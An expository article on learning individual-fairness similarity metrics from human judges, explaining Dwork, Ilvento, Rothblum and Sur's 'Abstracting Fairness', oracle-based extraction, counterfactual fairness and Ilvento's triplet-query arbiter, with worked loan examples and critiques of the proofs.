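# Learning Fairness Metrics from Human Arbiters: "Abstracting Fairness" by Dwork, Ilvento, Rothblum and Sur

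## Why does individual fairness need a judge of similarity?

Individual fairness is a standard for automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place. It requires a decision rule to treat two people similarly whenever they are similar for the task at hand. Applying it therefore requires a similarity metric, a function that gives the distance between any two people for one task, from 0 (alike) to 1 (entirely unlike). For most tasks nobody has such a function. *Abstracting Fairness* (Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under some assumptions, a rough metric can be learned from a judge who can tell a fair decision rule from an unfair one without being able to say how.

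"Abstracting Fairness" is by Cynthia Dwork, Christina Ilvento and Pragya Sur, then all at Harvard, and Guy Rothblum of the Weizmann Institute in Israel. They presented it in June 2020 at the first Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), a venue for theory about privacy and fairness, which had moved online because of the pandemic. It is a theory paper with definitions, algorithms and theorems but no experiments, and no human judge took part. Roth (2020), in the preface to *1st Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing*, wrote that some of the programme aimed to make "strong but to-date impractical fairness constraints more actionable", and individual fairness is a good example of such a constraint.

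### Treating similar people similarly

A classifier is a rule that gives each person a decision, in the simplest case 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Most definitions of a fair classifier fall into two families, and the older and more widely used one compares groups. Statistical parity, for instance, requires the same acceptance rate in every demographic group. A classifier can meet this requirement and still treat qualified people unfairly, as an example in De Raaij's Harvard lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) shows. Two groups each have four people, two of them qualified. A classifier gets every decision right in the first group and wrong in the second. Both groups have an acceptance rate of one half, so parity holds, but in the second group the two unqualified people are accepted and the two qualified people are rejected. Stricter group criteria rule this case out, but several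 of them conflict with one another except in special circumstances, such as when both groups contain the same share of qualified people.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced individual fairness partly in response to such cases. In one of its examples, the most talented minority students go into science and engineering, while the most talented majority students go into finance. An employer who ignores group membership and looks for economics graduates will pick the wrong members of the minority, even if it hires from both groups at equal rates. In a 2016 interview with Quanta Magazine, *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair*, Dwork concluded that a minority student of mathematics should count as similar to a majority student of finance. The "awareness" in the paper's title refers to this attention to group membership. The example also hints at a difficulty,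 because recognizing the two students as similar requires knowledge of both cultures that a comparison of their transcripts would not provide.

The formal condition allows for decisions with an element of chance. Let p(u) be the probability that a classifier accepts person u, and let D(u, v) be the distance between u and v. The classifier is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v).

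(With more than two possible outcomes, the left-hand side becomes a distance between probability distributions. With two outcomes that distance is just the difference in acceptance probabilities.)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each apply for a loan. Ana and Ben pose nearly the same credit risk, and Carla is much riskier. The lender's first rule gives Ana an 80% chance of approval, Ben 75% and Carla 30%. A second rule is the same except that Ben's chance is 60%.

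| Pair | Distance D | Difference, first rule | Difference, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Ana and Carla | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ben and Carla | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The first rule is fair, but the second is unfair because it makes Ana and Ben differ by 0.20, when they may differ by at most 0.10. Their group membership affects the calculation only insofar as it was used to set the distances.

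By design, the metric does not determine which applicants a rule favours. A rule that gives Ana 20%, Ben 25% and Carla 70% produces the same differences as the first rule and is just as fair, though it favours the riskiest applicant. As Dwork and colleagues noted in 2011, one advertiser may want customers with good credit and another may want customers with poor credit, and both can respect the same metric. Each business specifies how much a bad decision harms it, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the classifier that minimises this harm while satisfying the condition for every pair.

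The condition is much stricter for deterministic classifiers, which accept each person with probability 0 or 1. Any two people either get the same treatment or differ by a full 1, so a deterministic classifier satisfies the condition only if every pair it separates is at distance exactly 1. None of the three applicants is that far from another, so a deterministic lender would have to approve all three or reject all three. *Abstracting Fairness* deals only with deterministic yes-or-no classifiers. A footnote in the paper requires every distance in the population to be 0 or 1, which is slightly stricter than necessary, since a classifier that accepts everyone is fair under any metric. Still, the metrics that allow a deterministic classifier to separate people are crude.

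### The missing metric

All of this requires the metric D, and in 2011 Dwork and colleagues called access to it one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Ideally, the metric would capture who is truly similar to whom. Failing that, they wanted society's best approximation, published and open to revision, perhaps imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. They noted that rough metrics are already in use, such as credit scores in lending and combinations of grades and test scores in admissions. They thought machine learning could supply distances between members of the same group, but expected to need human insight for distances across groups, which matter most for discrimination.

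Among other things, they suggested asking a panel of experts for the distance between chosen pairs of people. They left open how few answers would be enough, which matters because experts are expensive and a thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs.

Records of past decisions are also not enough to determine the metric. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* that turning a notion of similarity into a formal distance is an ill-posed problem without further context. Many distances fit the same data, and the fair one need not fit better than the others. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) object in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* that individual fairness moves the problem from defining what is fair to defining what is similar. That seems right, but the move can still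 be progress if people find similarity easier to define than fairness.

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, wrote that the need for a similarity metric had kept individual fairness from being used in practice, and proposed building one from a person's judgments about individuals. Seven years later, Olson and colleagues, including Sur, still describe the metric as the bottleneck, even in fields such as personalised medicine where adjusting results by group makes little sense.

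### Replacing the metric with a causal model

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) objected in *Counterfactual Fairness* that individual fairness offers no unified way to define similarity. They tried to do without a metric by defining fairness in terms of causes. A decision about someone is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. This in effect compares each person with a hypothetical version of themselves.

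To work out what that hypothetical person looks like, one needs a causal model. This is a diagram of which attributes influence which, together with an equation for each influence. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give a compact example. A tax authority uses income to predict fraud, and the question is whether its classifier discriminates by nationality. Their model assumes that income, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals 0.5, plus 0.2 for locals, plus a personal term that stands for everything else. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. The calculation has three steps:

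1. Recover Bob's personal term from his record: 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2.
2. Change his nationality to immigrant and leave the personal term alone.
3. Recompute his income: 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

The classifier treats Bob fairly if it classifies him the same way whether his income is 0.7 or 0.9. Suppose it flags everyone with an income below 0.8. It then flags Bob the immigrant, whose income is 0.7, but not Bob the local, whose income is 0.9, so it doesn't treat Bob fairly.

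If an analyst instead claims that nationality has no influence on income, then in the new model Bob's income stays at 0.9 when his nationality changes, and the same classifier passes. Bob and the classifier are unchanged, so the result differs only because the analyst removed an arrow from the model's diagram.

*Abstracting Fairness* was prompted by the fact that a blatantly unfair classifier can satisfy the definition if its maker pairs it with a contrived causal model. In the paper's example, a home lender submits a classifier with a causal model in which zip code stands in for race, and the pair meets the definition while hiding racial bias. The paper gives this example only one sentence, but a lemma of Kusner and colleagues suggests how it could work. Any classifier passes if it uses only attributes that the protected attribute does not influence, directly or indirectly. If the model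 omits every causal path from race to zip code, the lender may use zip codes freely. The definition would then formally permit redlining, the practice of denying financial services to certain neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of color. Yet in a policing example of their own, Kusner and colleagues include a causal path from race to neighbourhood, because historically segregated housing makes where a person lives depend on race.

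Data can sometimes expose the contrived model, but not in general. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, and that even experiments on every variable would not single out the true one. They advised treating the untestable parts of a model as conjectures. Their main experiment shows that different models can lead to different predictors, each fair according to its own model. They built two predictors of first-year grades from the records of 21,790 law students, one using a model with a hidden "knowledge" variable and the other using a model with separate error terms for each score.

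Later researchers have tried to measure the damage that a wrong model does. Kilbertus and colleagues computed the worst case when two attributes share a hidden cause that the model leaves out. They found that even with a lot of hidden influence, counterfactually fair predictors lost less fairness than ordinary ones. But the method assumes that the model's structure is roughly right, so it protects against honest mistakes but probably not much against a lender who designs the model to make a classifier pass as fair.

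Valério and colleagues average over many plausible models instead of relying on one. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18 possible diagrams, so they let an algorithm propose diagrams from the data, subject to whatever rules an analyst imposes. In one test on artificial data, they forbade any arrow from the protected attribute to one of two features. The audit then looked more favourable, because the measured rate of changed decisions fell, and more certain, because the classifiers' scores varied less across the plausible diagrams. For a random forest, the average variance fell to 0.0017, from 0.0166 under their most informed rules. Their measure of disagreement among the diagrams as a whole rose from 0.15 to 0.54, but an auditor would have to know to look for this warning sign. The method still requires someone to decide which arrows it is legitimate to forbid.

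So the causal approach, much like the metric, needs a person who understands the situation well enough to say that the formal specification is wrong. Dwork et al. (2020) cite the maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful, and ask what it can mean for a classifier to be fair relative to a model that is certainly wrong. They answer by making that person part of the mathematical framework.

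### Contexts, the oracle and the set T

Dwork and colleagues treat any definition of fairness as a list of pairs. Each pair is a classifier and a context, which is whatever other information the definition needs. The context is a causal model for counterfactual fairness and a metric for individual fairness. A pair is valid if the classifier satisfies the definition in that context. The lender's pair is valid even though its zip code model is contrived, because validity doesn't depend on whether the context is any good.

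That judgment falls to an oracle, the formal stand-in for the expert. An oracle takes a valid pair and either accepts or rejects it, without giving reasons. Formally, an oracle is just the collection of valid pairs it accepts, so it could be a person, an algorithm or a benchmark test. "Abstracting Fairness" does not assume any particular rule for accepting pairs. An expert could, for example, know the true causal model and accept only pairs that contain it, or accept any model with certain reasonable properties.

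"Abstracting Fairness" uses T for the set of classifiers that the oracle accepts in at least one context. T is the hidden "truth" about fairness, and the paper's aim is to recover it from the oracle's answers alone.

Suppose the three loan applicants now have cruder distances, with Ana and Ben at distance 0 from each other and Carla at distance 1 from both. Each classifier is written as three digits, for Ana, Ben and Carla in that order, with 1 for approval and 0 for denial. A reasonable causal model makes 110 and 001 valid, and a contrived one makes 100 valid. An oracle that accepts only the reasonable model paired with 110 or 001 has T = {110, 001}. It rejects 100, which separates Ana from Ben, and also 111, which approves everybody and is valid in any context. An oracle can be stricter than the definition but never more lenient, because it receives only pairs that already satisfy the definition.

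The two classifiers left in T, 110 and 001, make opposite decisions about every applicant. T may contain many classifiers with different outcomes, because the framework does not assume that there is one correct decision for each person. But both classifiers treat Ana and Ben alike and Carla differently. A metric records this shared judgment about who is similar, not who should get the money.

"Abstracting Fairness" also assumes that each person has a unique list of recorded attributes and that these attributes suffice for fair classification. The paper calls the question of whether they do suffice fascinating but beyond its reach, and adds that assuming it only strengthens the contribution, since one can read the work as a set of negative results. That is a reasonable defence for the theorems, but it helps much less if one hopes to use the framework on real loan files. Suppose that two applicants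 have both missed six payments, one through carelessness and the other during a stay in hospital, and that the file records only the missed payments. No classifier that works from the file can tell them apart, and an oracle that only accepts or rejects such classifiers cannot point out what is missing.

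## What can be learned from a judge who only accepts or rejects classifiers?

If the oracle always gives its true verdict, an analyst can find T by pairing every possible classifier with every possible context, dropping the pairs that fail the fairness definition, showing the oracle the rest, and recording each classifier it ever accepts. Dwork and colleagues prove in their first theorem that this works for any definition of fairness and any such oracle, provided the analyst can list all the contexts in a time that depends only on the size of the population. For causal models, this means limiting the number of variables and the complexity of the equations. Without a limit, the search might never end, because the oracle could reject a classifier in a million contexts and accept it in the next.

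The procedure requires an enormous number of judgments. A population of n people has 2^n yes-or-no classifiers, so 20 people have 1,048,576. An expert who judged one a minute, day and night, would need about two years to judge them all in a single context. For 300 people there are about 2 × 10^90. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is inefficient and that its success is unsurprising given the assumption about contexts. They call the result conceptual. It establishes that the expert's verdicts contain everything the expert regards as fair, even if neither the expert nor the analyst can write down the true causal model. This also holds for a poor expert, so if the expert accepts some unfair classifiers, T includes them and the procedure returns them with the rest.

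### From classifiers to distances

Every classifier in T defines a coarse metric, with distance 0 between people who get the same decision and distance 1 between people who get different ones. This satisfies the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from a to c is never more than the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. If a and c get different decisions, b's decision must differ from one of theirs, so the distances from a to b and from b to c add up to at least 1.

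In the loan example, 110 and 001 each yield the metric the example started from. A lender who adopts it must give Ana and Ben the same chance of approval but can set Carla's freely. So the metric also covers rules the oracle never saw, including randomized ones.

To get distances between 0 and 1, Dwork and colleagues suggest using k oracles with different tolerances for unfairness. Oracle i treats two people as different only if their true distance exceeds i/k. (The paper prints the threshold as k/i, which is never below 1, so every oracle would treat everyone as alike.) With ten oracles, the four strictest treat two people at distance 0.47 as different and the other six treat them as alike, so their distance must be between 0.4 and 0.5.

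But similarity up to a threshold is not transitive. Suppose Dora, Emil and Faye have credit risks of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and the distance between two people is the difference in their risks. At a threshold of 0.5, Dora is similar to Emil and Emil is similar to Faye, but Dora is not similar to Faye. No division of the three into groups can put every similar pair together and keep Dora and Faye apart. In *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021), a classifier is fair if it gives the same decision to any two people whose distance is within the threshold. A fair classifier must then treat Dora like Emil and Emil like Faye, so only 000 and 111, which give all three the same decision, are fair. Both put Dora and Faye at distance 0, although their true distance is 0.8.

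The proposal suits metrics that come from a tree of nested groups, such as professions divided into specialisms. These metrics are called ultrametrics, which means the distance from a to c never exceeds the larger of the distances from a to b and from b to c. *Axiomatic Construction of Hierarchical Clustering in Asymmetric Networks* (2013) proves that cutting an ultrametric at any threshold leaves cleanly separated groups. *Hierarchical Linkage Clustering Beyond Binary Trees and Ultrametrics* (2025) notes the converse, that every such tree defines an ultrametric. Credit risk on a line is not an ultrametric, because if a to b and b to c are each 0.4, a to c can be 0.8. Even with an ultrametric, a yes-or-no classifier makes only two groups, so finding three or more takes several members of T.

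Dwork and colleagues point to a procedure by Ilvento for combining the thresholds. But her thresholds apply to the distance from one chosen person. Everyone is either within 0.5 of Dora or not, so this always gives two groups, whatever the metric. Here it gives 110, which separates Emil from Faye, and an oracle with a tolerance of 0.5 would reject it as unfair. So her procedure needs answers to a question that this oracle doesn't answer.

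### An oracle with blurred vision

Real experts are unlikely to distinguish a fair classifier from one that differs from it in a single decision. Dwork and colleagues therefore define weak oracles, which accept every classifier in T, reject any that is far from all of T, and may accept or reject the rest. What one can learn from a weak oracle depends on how one measures the distance between classifiers.

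The simplest measure is the Hamming distance, the number of people on whom two classifiers disagree. Suppose a weak oracle accepts only classifiers that differ from some member of T on at most δ = 10 people, and the members of T differ from one another on more than 4δ = 40 people. Two accepted classifiers close to the same member then differ on at most 20 people, while two close to different members differ on more than 40 − 10 − 10 = 20. The analyst can therefore put accepted classifiers in the same cluster whenever they differ on 20 people or fewer. Each cluster will correspond to exactly one member of T, and any classifier in the cluster will differ from that member on at most 10 people.

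An oracle of this kind must still know roughly who should get the loan. The paper's main technical result concerns an oracle that may only have a sense of who should be treated like whom. Here, the distance of a classifier c from a member t of T is the transportation cost C(t→c), the share of all pairs of people whom t treats alike and c treats differently. If t's coarse metric is the right one, these are exactly the pairs for which c violates individual fairness. The oracle must reject c if this cost exceeds δ for every t in T, where δ is now a share of pairs.

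This cost can be zero from each of two classifiers to a third, yet large from one of the two to the other. Take four people, who form six pairs, and let t1 = 1100 and t2 = 1010. The constant classifier 1111 separates nobody, so its cost is 0 from both t1 and t2. But t1 treats persons 1 and 2 alike, and also treats persons 3 and 4 alike, while t2 separates both pairs, so C(t1→t2) = 2/6.

The cost satisfies the triangle inequality if the arrows are followed in order, although Dwork and colleagues conclude that it does not. Suppose u treats a pair alike and w separates it. Any classifier v either separates the pair, which adds to C(u→v), or treats it alike, which adds to C(v→w). So C(u→w) is never more than C(u→v) + C(v→w). In the example, C(t1→t2) is 2/6, which is less than C(t1→1111) + C(1111→t2) = 0 + 4/6. The inequality fails if the last arrow is reversed, because C(t1→1111) + C(t2→1111)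 is 0. Clustering by Hamming distance relied on this reversed version when it inferred that two things close to the same thing are close to each other.

The cost also ignores direction. A classifier and its reverse, such as 1100 and 0011, treat the same pairs alike, so the cost between them is 0. Even at δ = 0, the oracle may accept the reverse of a fair classifier, and its answers may not show which of the two is in T. Dwork and colleagues therefore aim to recover partitions of the population into two groups, without determining which group gets the loan. They add that extraction is easier with a symmetric cost, which counts every pair that one classifier separates and the other doesn't. Under that cost, the distance between 1111 and t1 is 4/6, and the ordinary triangle inequality holds.

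### Sorting and merging the accepted classifiers

The first algorithm, Fuzzy Extraction, again tries every classifier and collects those that the weak oracle accepts. It then has to determine which of them are close to the same member of T.

Moving even a few people out of their group separates many pairs. With 10,000 people there are 49,995,000 pairs, so δ = 0.001 allows a classifier to separate up to 49,995 pairs that t treats alike. If t divides the population evenly, moving 10 people out of a group of 5,000 separates them from 4,990 others, which makes 49,900 pairs and nearly reaches the limit. An accepted classifier near t must therefore keep each of t's groups almost whole. It either puts the two groups on opposite sides and nearly reproduces t's partition, or puts them on the same side and accepts or rejects almost everyone.

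Classifiers that accept or reject almost everyone are the troublesome ones, because they can be close to several members of T at once. Fuzzy Extraction discards any classifier with a share of at most √(2δ) of the population on one side, which here means 447 people. (It handles the two constant classifiers separately.) It then picks one of the remaining classifiers and compares it with each of the others. Two classifiers belong together if each side of one lands on a single side of the other, give or take 447 people. The algorithm repeats this with whatever is left over. Finally, each cluster consists of two "orbits", one for each direction, so that near-copies of t stay apart from near-copies of its reverse. (The lemma behind the comparison contains a misprint, since its condition fails even for two identical classifiers. The test in the algorithm itself is sound.)

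By now any classifier from an orbit is a good estimate of t's partition. In the example it has at most 10 of the 10,000 people on the wrong side, but the analyst doesn't know which 10. The second algorithm, Sharp Extraction, tries to identify people whose side is certain, using two operations:

- **MergeOnes** combines several classifiers into one that accepts everyone whom any of them accepts.
- **MergeZeros** combines them into one that rejects everyone whom any of them rejects.

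Suppose there are eight people, far too few for the theorem to apply, and that t is 11110000 and another accepted classifier is 11101000. MergeOnes gives 11111000, which accepts everyone t accepts, so t must reject persons 6 to 8. MergeZeros gives 11100000, which accepts only people t accepts, so t must accept persons 1 to 3, and only persons 4 and 5 remain in doubt.

The analyst doesn't know which classifier in the orbit is t, and merging the whole orbit could leave almost everyone in doubt. So Sharp Extraction first screens the orbit. It keeps a classifier for MergeOnes only if merging it with any other member of the orbit always gives a classifier in the orbit, and it does the same for MergeZeros. According to Dwork and colleagues, t always survives the screening. The algorithm then merges the survivors into two classifiers, P and Q. Up to a possible reversal, t rejects everyone P rejects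 and accepts everyone Q accepts.

The main theorem also limits how many people P and Q miss. If one of t's groups contains a share τ of the population, the number missed in that group is at most

n × (τ − √(τ² − 2δ)) / 2.

For an even split of 10,000 people and δ = 0.001, this is about 10 people on each side. The bound is looser for a small group. If t accepts only 1,000 of the 10,000, Q may miss 52 of them.

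This argument seems to have a gap. Merging t with another classifier in its orbit gives a classifier within δ of t, since the merged classifier separates only pairs that the other classifier already separated. But a weak oracle may either accept or reject a classifier that is within δ but not in T. It may therefore reject the merged classifier, which is then not in the orbit, and t fails the screening. This happens, for example, if the oracle accepts only t and a copy of t with one accepted and one rejected person swapped.

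A better algorithm would not fully fix this. Suppose the oracle accepts exactly the classifiers formed by taking one fixed even split of 10,000 people and swapping one accepted person with one rejected person. The cost between any two of these classifiers is below 0.0004, so at δ = 0.001 any of them could be the only member of T. But for any two people, at least one of these classifiers treats them differently, so the oracle's answers cannot identify thousands of people who are certainly on the same side. The screening argument works if the oracle also accepts every merger of a member of T with another classifier in its orbit, but the definition of a weak oracle doesn't require that. None of this affects the estimate from Fuzzy Extraction, with its 10 unidentified errors.

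The detailed proofs might contain such a condition. Dwork and colleagues defer them to a "full paper", which does not appear to have come out. The conference version names the preprint as the full version, but the preprint has only the same proof sketches. Dwork's CV, which covers publications up to 2023, lists only the conference paper, and *Christina Ilvento*, an index of Ilvento's papers up to 2024, lists no later version.

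### How mild are the assumptions?

The main theorem depends on three conditions:

1. Every member of T, apart from constant classifiers, puts more than a share 2√(2δ) of the population on each side.
2. Two members of T that are not each other's reverse sort the population into four cells: people both accept, people both reject, and people whom only one or only the other accepts. At most one cell may be empty, and each of the others must hold more than a share 2√(2δ) of the population.
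3. If T contains a classifier but not its reverse, the weak oracle rejects everything that nearly matches the reverse.

Condition 2 is presumably meant for distinct, non-constant classifiers, since a constant classifier always leaves two cells empty. It is very strict. At δ = 0.001, every occupied cell must hold more than 8.9% of the population. A rule that approves the safest 40% of applicants and one that approves the safest 45% therefore cannot both be in T, because only 5% of applicants fall between the two cutoffs. Both could be in T only if δ were below about 0.0003.

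In general, two different partitions occupy at least three cells, so three times 2√(2δ) must be less than 1, which means δ must be below 1/72, or about 1.4% of pairs. If the partitions occupy all four cells, the limit is 1/128. An expert who sorts people into classes of equals, and accepts any classifier that keeps each class together, can have at most 11 classes at δ = 0.001, which is quite coarse for a population of 10,000. Dwork and colleagues write that they don't know whether this condition can be relaxed.

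In their introduction, Dwork et al. mention only a version of condition 3, which they call mild. That version requires the oracle to reject the near-copies of a reverse if it rejects the reverse itself. The theorem requires more, because the oracle must reject the reverse whenever T does not contain it. An oracle with T = {110} would have to reject 001, although both classifiers treat the same people alike. The oracle therefore needs some idea of who should get the loan, which removes some of the freedom that made the transportation cost attractive.

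### Is there always a metric at the heart of fairness?

Dwork and colleagues regard their results as evidence for the conjecture that "a metric is always at the heart of fairness", because an expert's verdicts yield a metric even if the expert thinks entirely in terms of causal models.

But every classifier, fair or unfair, induces a coarse metric. The classifier 100, which gives Ana a loan and denies one to Ben, yields a metric in which Ana and Ben are entirely unlike. The extraction is informative because the expert rejected 100 and accepted 110, and converting a classifier into a metric adds no information. So the mere existence of a metric is weak evidence for the conjecture.

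Different members of T can also induce different metrics. If T contains both 1100 and 1010, persons 1 and 2 are at distance 0 in the first metric and 1 in the second. Taking the larger distance for each pair makes both classifiers fair, but it also puts all four people at distance 1 from one another, so every classifier is fair, including those the expert rejected. Taking the smaller distance doesn't even give a metric, because person 1 is then at distance 0 from person 2, and person 2 from person 4, but persons 1 and 4 are at distance 1.

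The conjecture seems much more plausible for an expert whose verdicts come from one notion of similarity. If the expert accepts exactly the classifiers that keep certain classes of people together, taking the largest distance over all of T recovers those classes. For other experts, some metric will always fit the accepted classifiers, but it may fit many rejected ones just as well. The theorems do not establish which kind of expert is typical, because they place no restriction on why an oracle accepts a classifier.

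## What changes when the judge is asked about people instead of classifiers?

Each question becomes much smaller, and there are far fewer to ask, because 300 people form only 44,850 pairs but the number of possible classifiers for them is astronomical. A year before "Abstracting Fairness", Ilvento showed how to approximate the distances between people by asking a judge to compare a few of them at a time. Her judge never sees a classifier or decides who should get the loan, so the problem of telling a classifier from its reverse doesn't arise.

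Ilvento calls this judge a human fairness arbiter. The arbiter is fair-minded and knows the field well enough to recognize who is similar to whom, but need not explain how. In the main results the arbiter never changes her mind or contradicts herself, and if there are several arbiters, they always agree. They answer two kinds of question:

- A triplet query: is person a more similar to b or to c?
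- A real-valued query: how far apart are u and v, on a scale from 0 to 1?

Ilvento expects people to find triplet comparisons easy, since computer vision researchers have used them successfully. She expects numerical judgments to be hard because few people are used to rating similarity with a number, and each new number has to be consistent with all the earlier ones. Much of her paper is about replacing hard questions with easy ones.

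### Why an underestimate is good enough

Individual fairness uses the distance between two people to limit how differently a classifier may treat them, so underestimating that distance only makes the limit stricter. Ilvento calls D′ an α-submetric of the true metric D if D′ never exceeds D by more than α. A classifier that is fair under D′ violates the true condition by at most α. Subtracting α from every distance in D′, and setting any negative result to 0, removes this error.

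The simplest way to get an underestimate is to choose a reference person r and compare everyone's distance from r. By the triangle inequality, D(r, x) ≤ D(r, y) + D(x, y), so D(r, x) − D(r, y) ≤ D(x, y). The same holds with x and y swapped, and therefore

|D(r, x) − D(r, y)| ≤ D(x, y).

The left-hand side may be much too small. If x and y are both at distance 0.3 from r, the left-hand side is 0, although x and y could be up to 0.6 apart.

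### Sort first, measure afterwards

Ilvento's first algorithm uses triplets to sort people by distance from r, then uses a few numbers to label the sorted list. Suppose the true distance between two loan applicants is the difference in their credit risk, which the arbiter senses but cannot state. The reference person, Rosa, has a risk of 0.40, and α is 0.1.

| Applicant | Hidden risk | Distance from Rosa | Does the analyst ask for it? | Label |
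|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 0.30 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.10 |
| Hana | 0.54 | 0.14 | No | 0.10 |
| Ivan | 0.59 | 0.19 | Yes | 0.10 |
| Jo | 0.95 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.55 |
| Kim | 1.00 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.55 |

1. The analyst inserts the applicants into a list one by one, each time asking questions such as "Is Rosa more similar to Hana or to Ivan?" Five people take at most eight triplets.
2. The analyst asks for the distances of the first and last people on the list, Gus and Kim. They are 0.10 and 0.60, which differ by more than α, so the analyst splits the list into the first three people and the last two.
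3. In the first part, Gus is at 0.10 and Ivan at 0.19. The difference is within α, so all three people get the lower figure, and nobody needs to ask about Hana.
4. In the second part, Jo is at 0.55 and Kim at 0.60, so both get 0.55.

The estimated distance between two applicants is the difference between their labels. For Ivan and Jo the estimate is 0.45, which exceeds the true distance of 0.36 by less than α. For Gus and Hana it is 0, although they are 0.24 apart, so the lender must treat them alike, which is safe but needlessly strict. A second reference person can correct this. Gus is 0.70 from Kim and Hana is 0.46, so using Kim as the reference recovers the full 0.24. With several reference people, Ilvento takes the largest estimate for each pair, and the result is still an α-submetric.

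A submetric can also contradict the arbiter. Hana is much closer to Ivan than to Gus, but she appears closer to Gus when they are compared by their exact distances from Rosa, because hers differs from Ivan's by 0.05 and from Gus's by 0.04. Ilvento points out that this doesn't violate individual fairness, which never requires a classifier to treat dissimilar people differently. It can still seem unfair, as in her example of a tax system that treats the richest and the poorest the same but the middle class differently.

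### How many questions does this take?

With five people the method saves only one number, but the saving grows quickly with more people. For N people and one reference person, Ilvento's theorem gives on the order of N log N triplets and max(1/α, log N) numbers. The second figure seems too low unless α is fixed, because the count can grow with the product of the two terms, (1/α) log N. Suppose α is 0.1 and the distances of 1,000 applicants from Rosa rise in eight jumps of slightly more than 0.1, scattered through the list. The analyst then has to find each jump separately, which takes 60 numbers or more. That is more than the roughly 10 the formula gives, but still far fewer than 1,000.

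The larger burden comes from the number of reference people. A submetric that puts everyone at distance 0 never overestimates a distance, but it forces the lender to treat all applicants alike. Ilvento therefore wants a nontrivial submetric, in which a large share of pairs keep at least a fraction c of their true distance. If u is within g of a reference person, every distance from u shrinks by at most 2g, so almost everybody should have a reference person nearby.

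Her theorem concerns reference people chosen at random. Suppose that a share a of the population each have at least a share b of the population within distance γ. Then

(1/b) × ln(1/(bδ))

reference people are enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, to put everyone in the share a within 3γ of one of them. Distances from these people shrink by at most 6γ, so any that are at least 6γ/(1 − c) keep the fraction c. If a share p of all pairs are that far apart, at least p − (1 − a)² of all pairs keep it. The subtracted term allows for pairs in which neither person has a reference person nearby.

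Ilvento illustrates these quantities with points in a square, where γ = 0.1, a = 0.31 and b = 0.04. At a failure probability of 0.05, the formula gives 156 reference people. For 1,000 applicants, that requires about 1.5 million triplets, three times the number of pairs (499,500). At ten seconds per triplet, one arbiter would need more than two years of full-time work.

The method therefore reduces the number of hard questions but not the total number of questions. To need even fewer numerical answers, Ilvento also lets the analyst ask "quad" queries, which are questions about whether a and b are farther apart than x and y. With about 1.1 million of these, the analyst can merge the 156 sorted lists into one and label it with perhaps a hundred numbers.

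In this example, the 156 reference people provide no guarantee, because for c = 1/2 the theorem covers only pairs at distance 1.2 or more, and the maximum distance is 1. A smaller γ covers closer pairs, but fewer people fall within that distance. If b shrinks with the square of γ, as it does for points spread evenly over a plane, γ = 0.025 covers pairs at distance 0.3 or more but requires about 3,600 reference people, which is more than the number of applicants.

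Ilvento calls her guarantees conservative and says she only wants to show that positive results are possible. If the analyst knows something about the metric, far fewer reference people may be enough. For example, if the metric is distance in a plane, distances to three reference people determine everyone's position, much as GPS uses distances to satellites. Ilvento thinks such simple metrics are more likely than they seem, because an arbiter cannot keep a whole college application in mind and probably compares applicants on a few impressions, such as talent and work ethic.

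### Applicants the arbiter never saw

To place an applicant who arrives later, Ilvento trains classifiers on the arbiter's answers. Each classifier predicts whether a person is within a certain threshold of a reference person. Suppose the thresholds are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and a newcomer is 0.6 from Rosa, the reference person. The correct predictions are no, no, no and yes, which put him between 0.5 and 0.75 from her. If the predictions conflict, the algorithm chooses the position that fits the most predictions. This is presumably the procedure for combining thresholds that Dwork and colleagues had in mind.

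Ilvento assumes that for every reference person there is a fixed set of thresholds that an algorithm can learn efficiently from labelled examples, to any desired accuracy. She considers this assumption relatively weak, and it does leave the form of the metric open. But it also treats a good part of the problem as already solved, because the recorded data must contain whatever the arbiter's judgment depends on, such as the hospital stay that explains an applicant's missed payments.

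The guarantee is also weaker for newcomers. The learned submetric may overestimate the distances of a small share of pairs by any amount, whereas individual fairness is supposed to protect every pair. Ilvento calls automating decisions in sensitive settings "a privilege and not a right". If arbiters agree with one another but the learning fails, she takes this as a possible sign that people should keep making the decisions.

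### An arbiter who finds some cases too close to call

In a relaxed version of the model, the arbiter may decline to compare two distances that are nearly equal. She always declines if they differ by no more than α_L, never declines if they differ by at least α_H, and may do either in between. The distances she reports may be wrong by up to α_H.

This reduces the work, because each sorted list now has only about 1/α_L distinguishable places. The analyst needs about 1/α_L numbers, however many people there are. With α_L = 0.1, 1,000 applicants and 156 reference people, the number of comparisons falls to about 520,000, which is still more than the number of pairs of applicants.

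The estimated distances are now less accurate and may be too high by 4α_H. If α_H is also 0.1, making the submetric safe means subtracting 0.4 from every distance, which reduces many of them to 0. This arbiter may be vague, but she still never gives a wrong comparison.

### Triplets alone, with mistakes

Olson and colleagues (May 2026) do without numerical questions and let the arbiter make mistakes. They assume that her answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons. If d is the true distance, the probability that she finds i closer to j than to k is

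exp(d²(i, k)) / (exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))).

If the two squared distances are equal, she is guessing. If k's is larger by 1, she answers correctly 73% of the time, and if it is larger by 3, 95% of the time.

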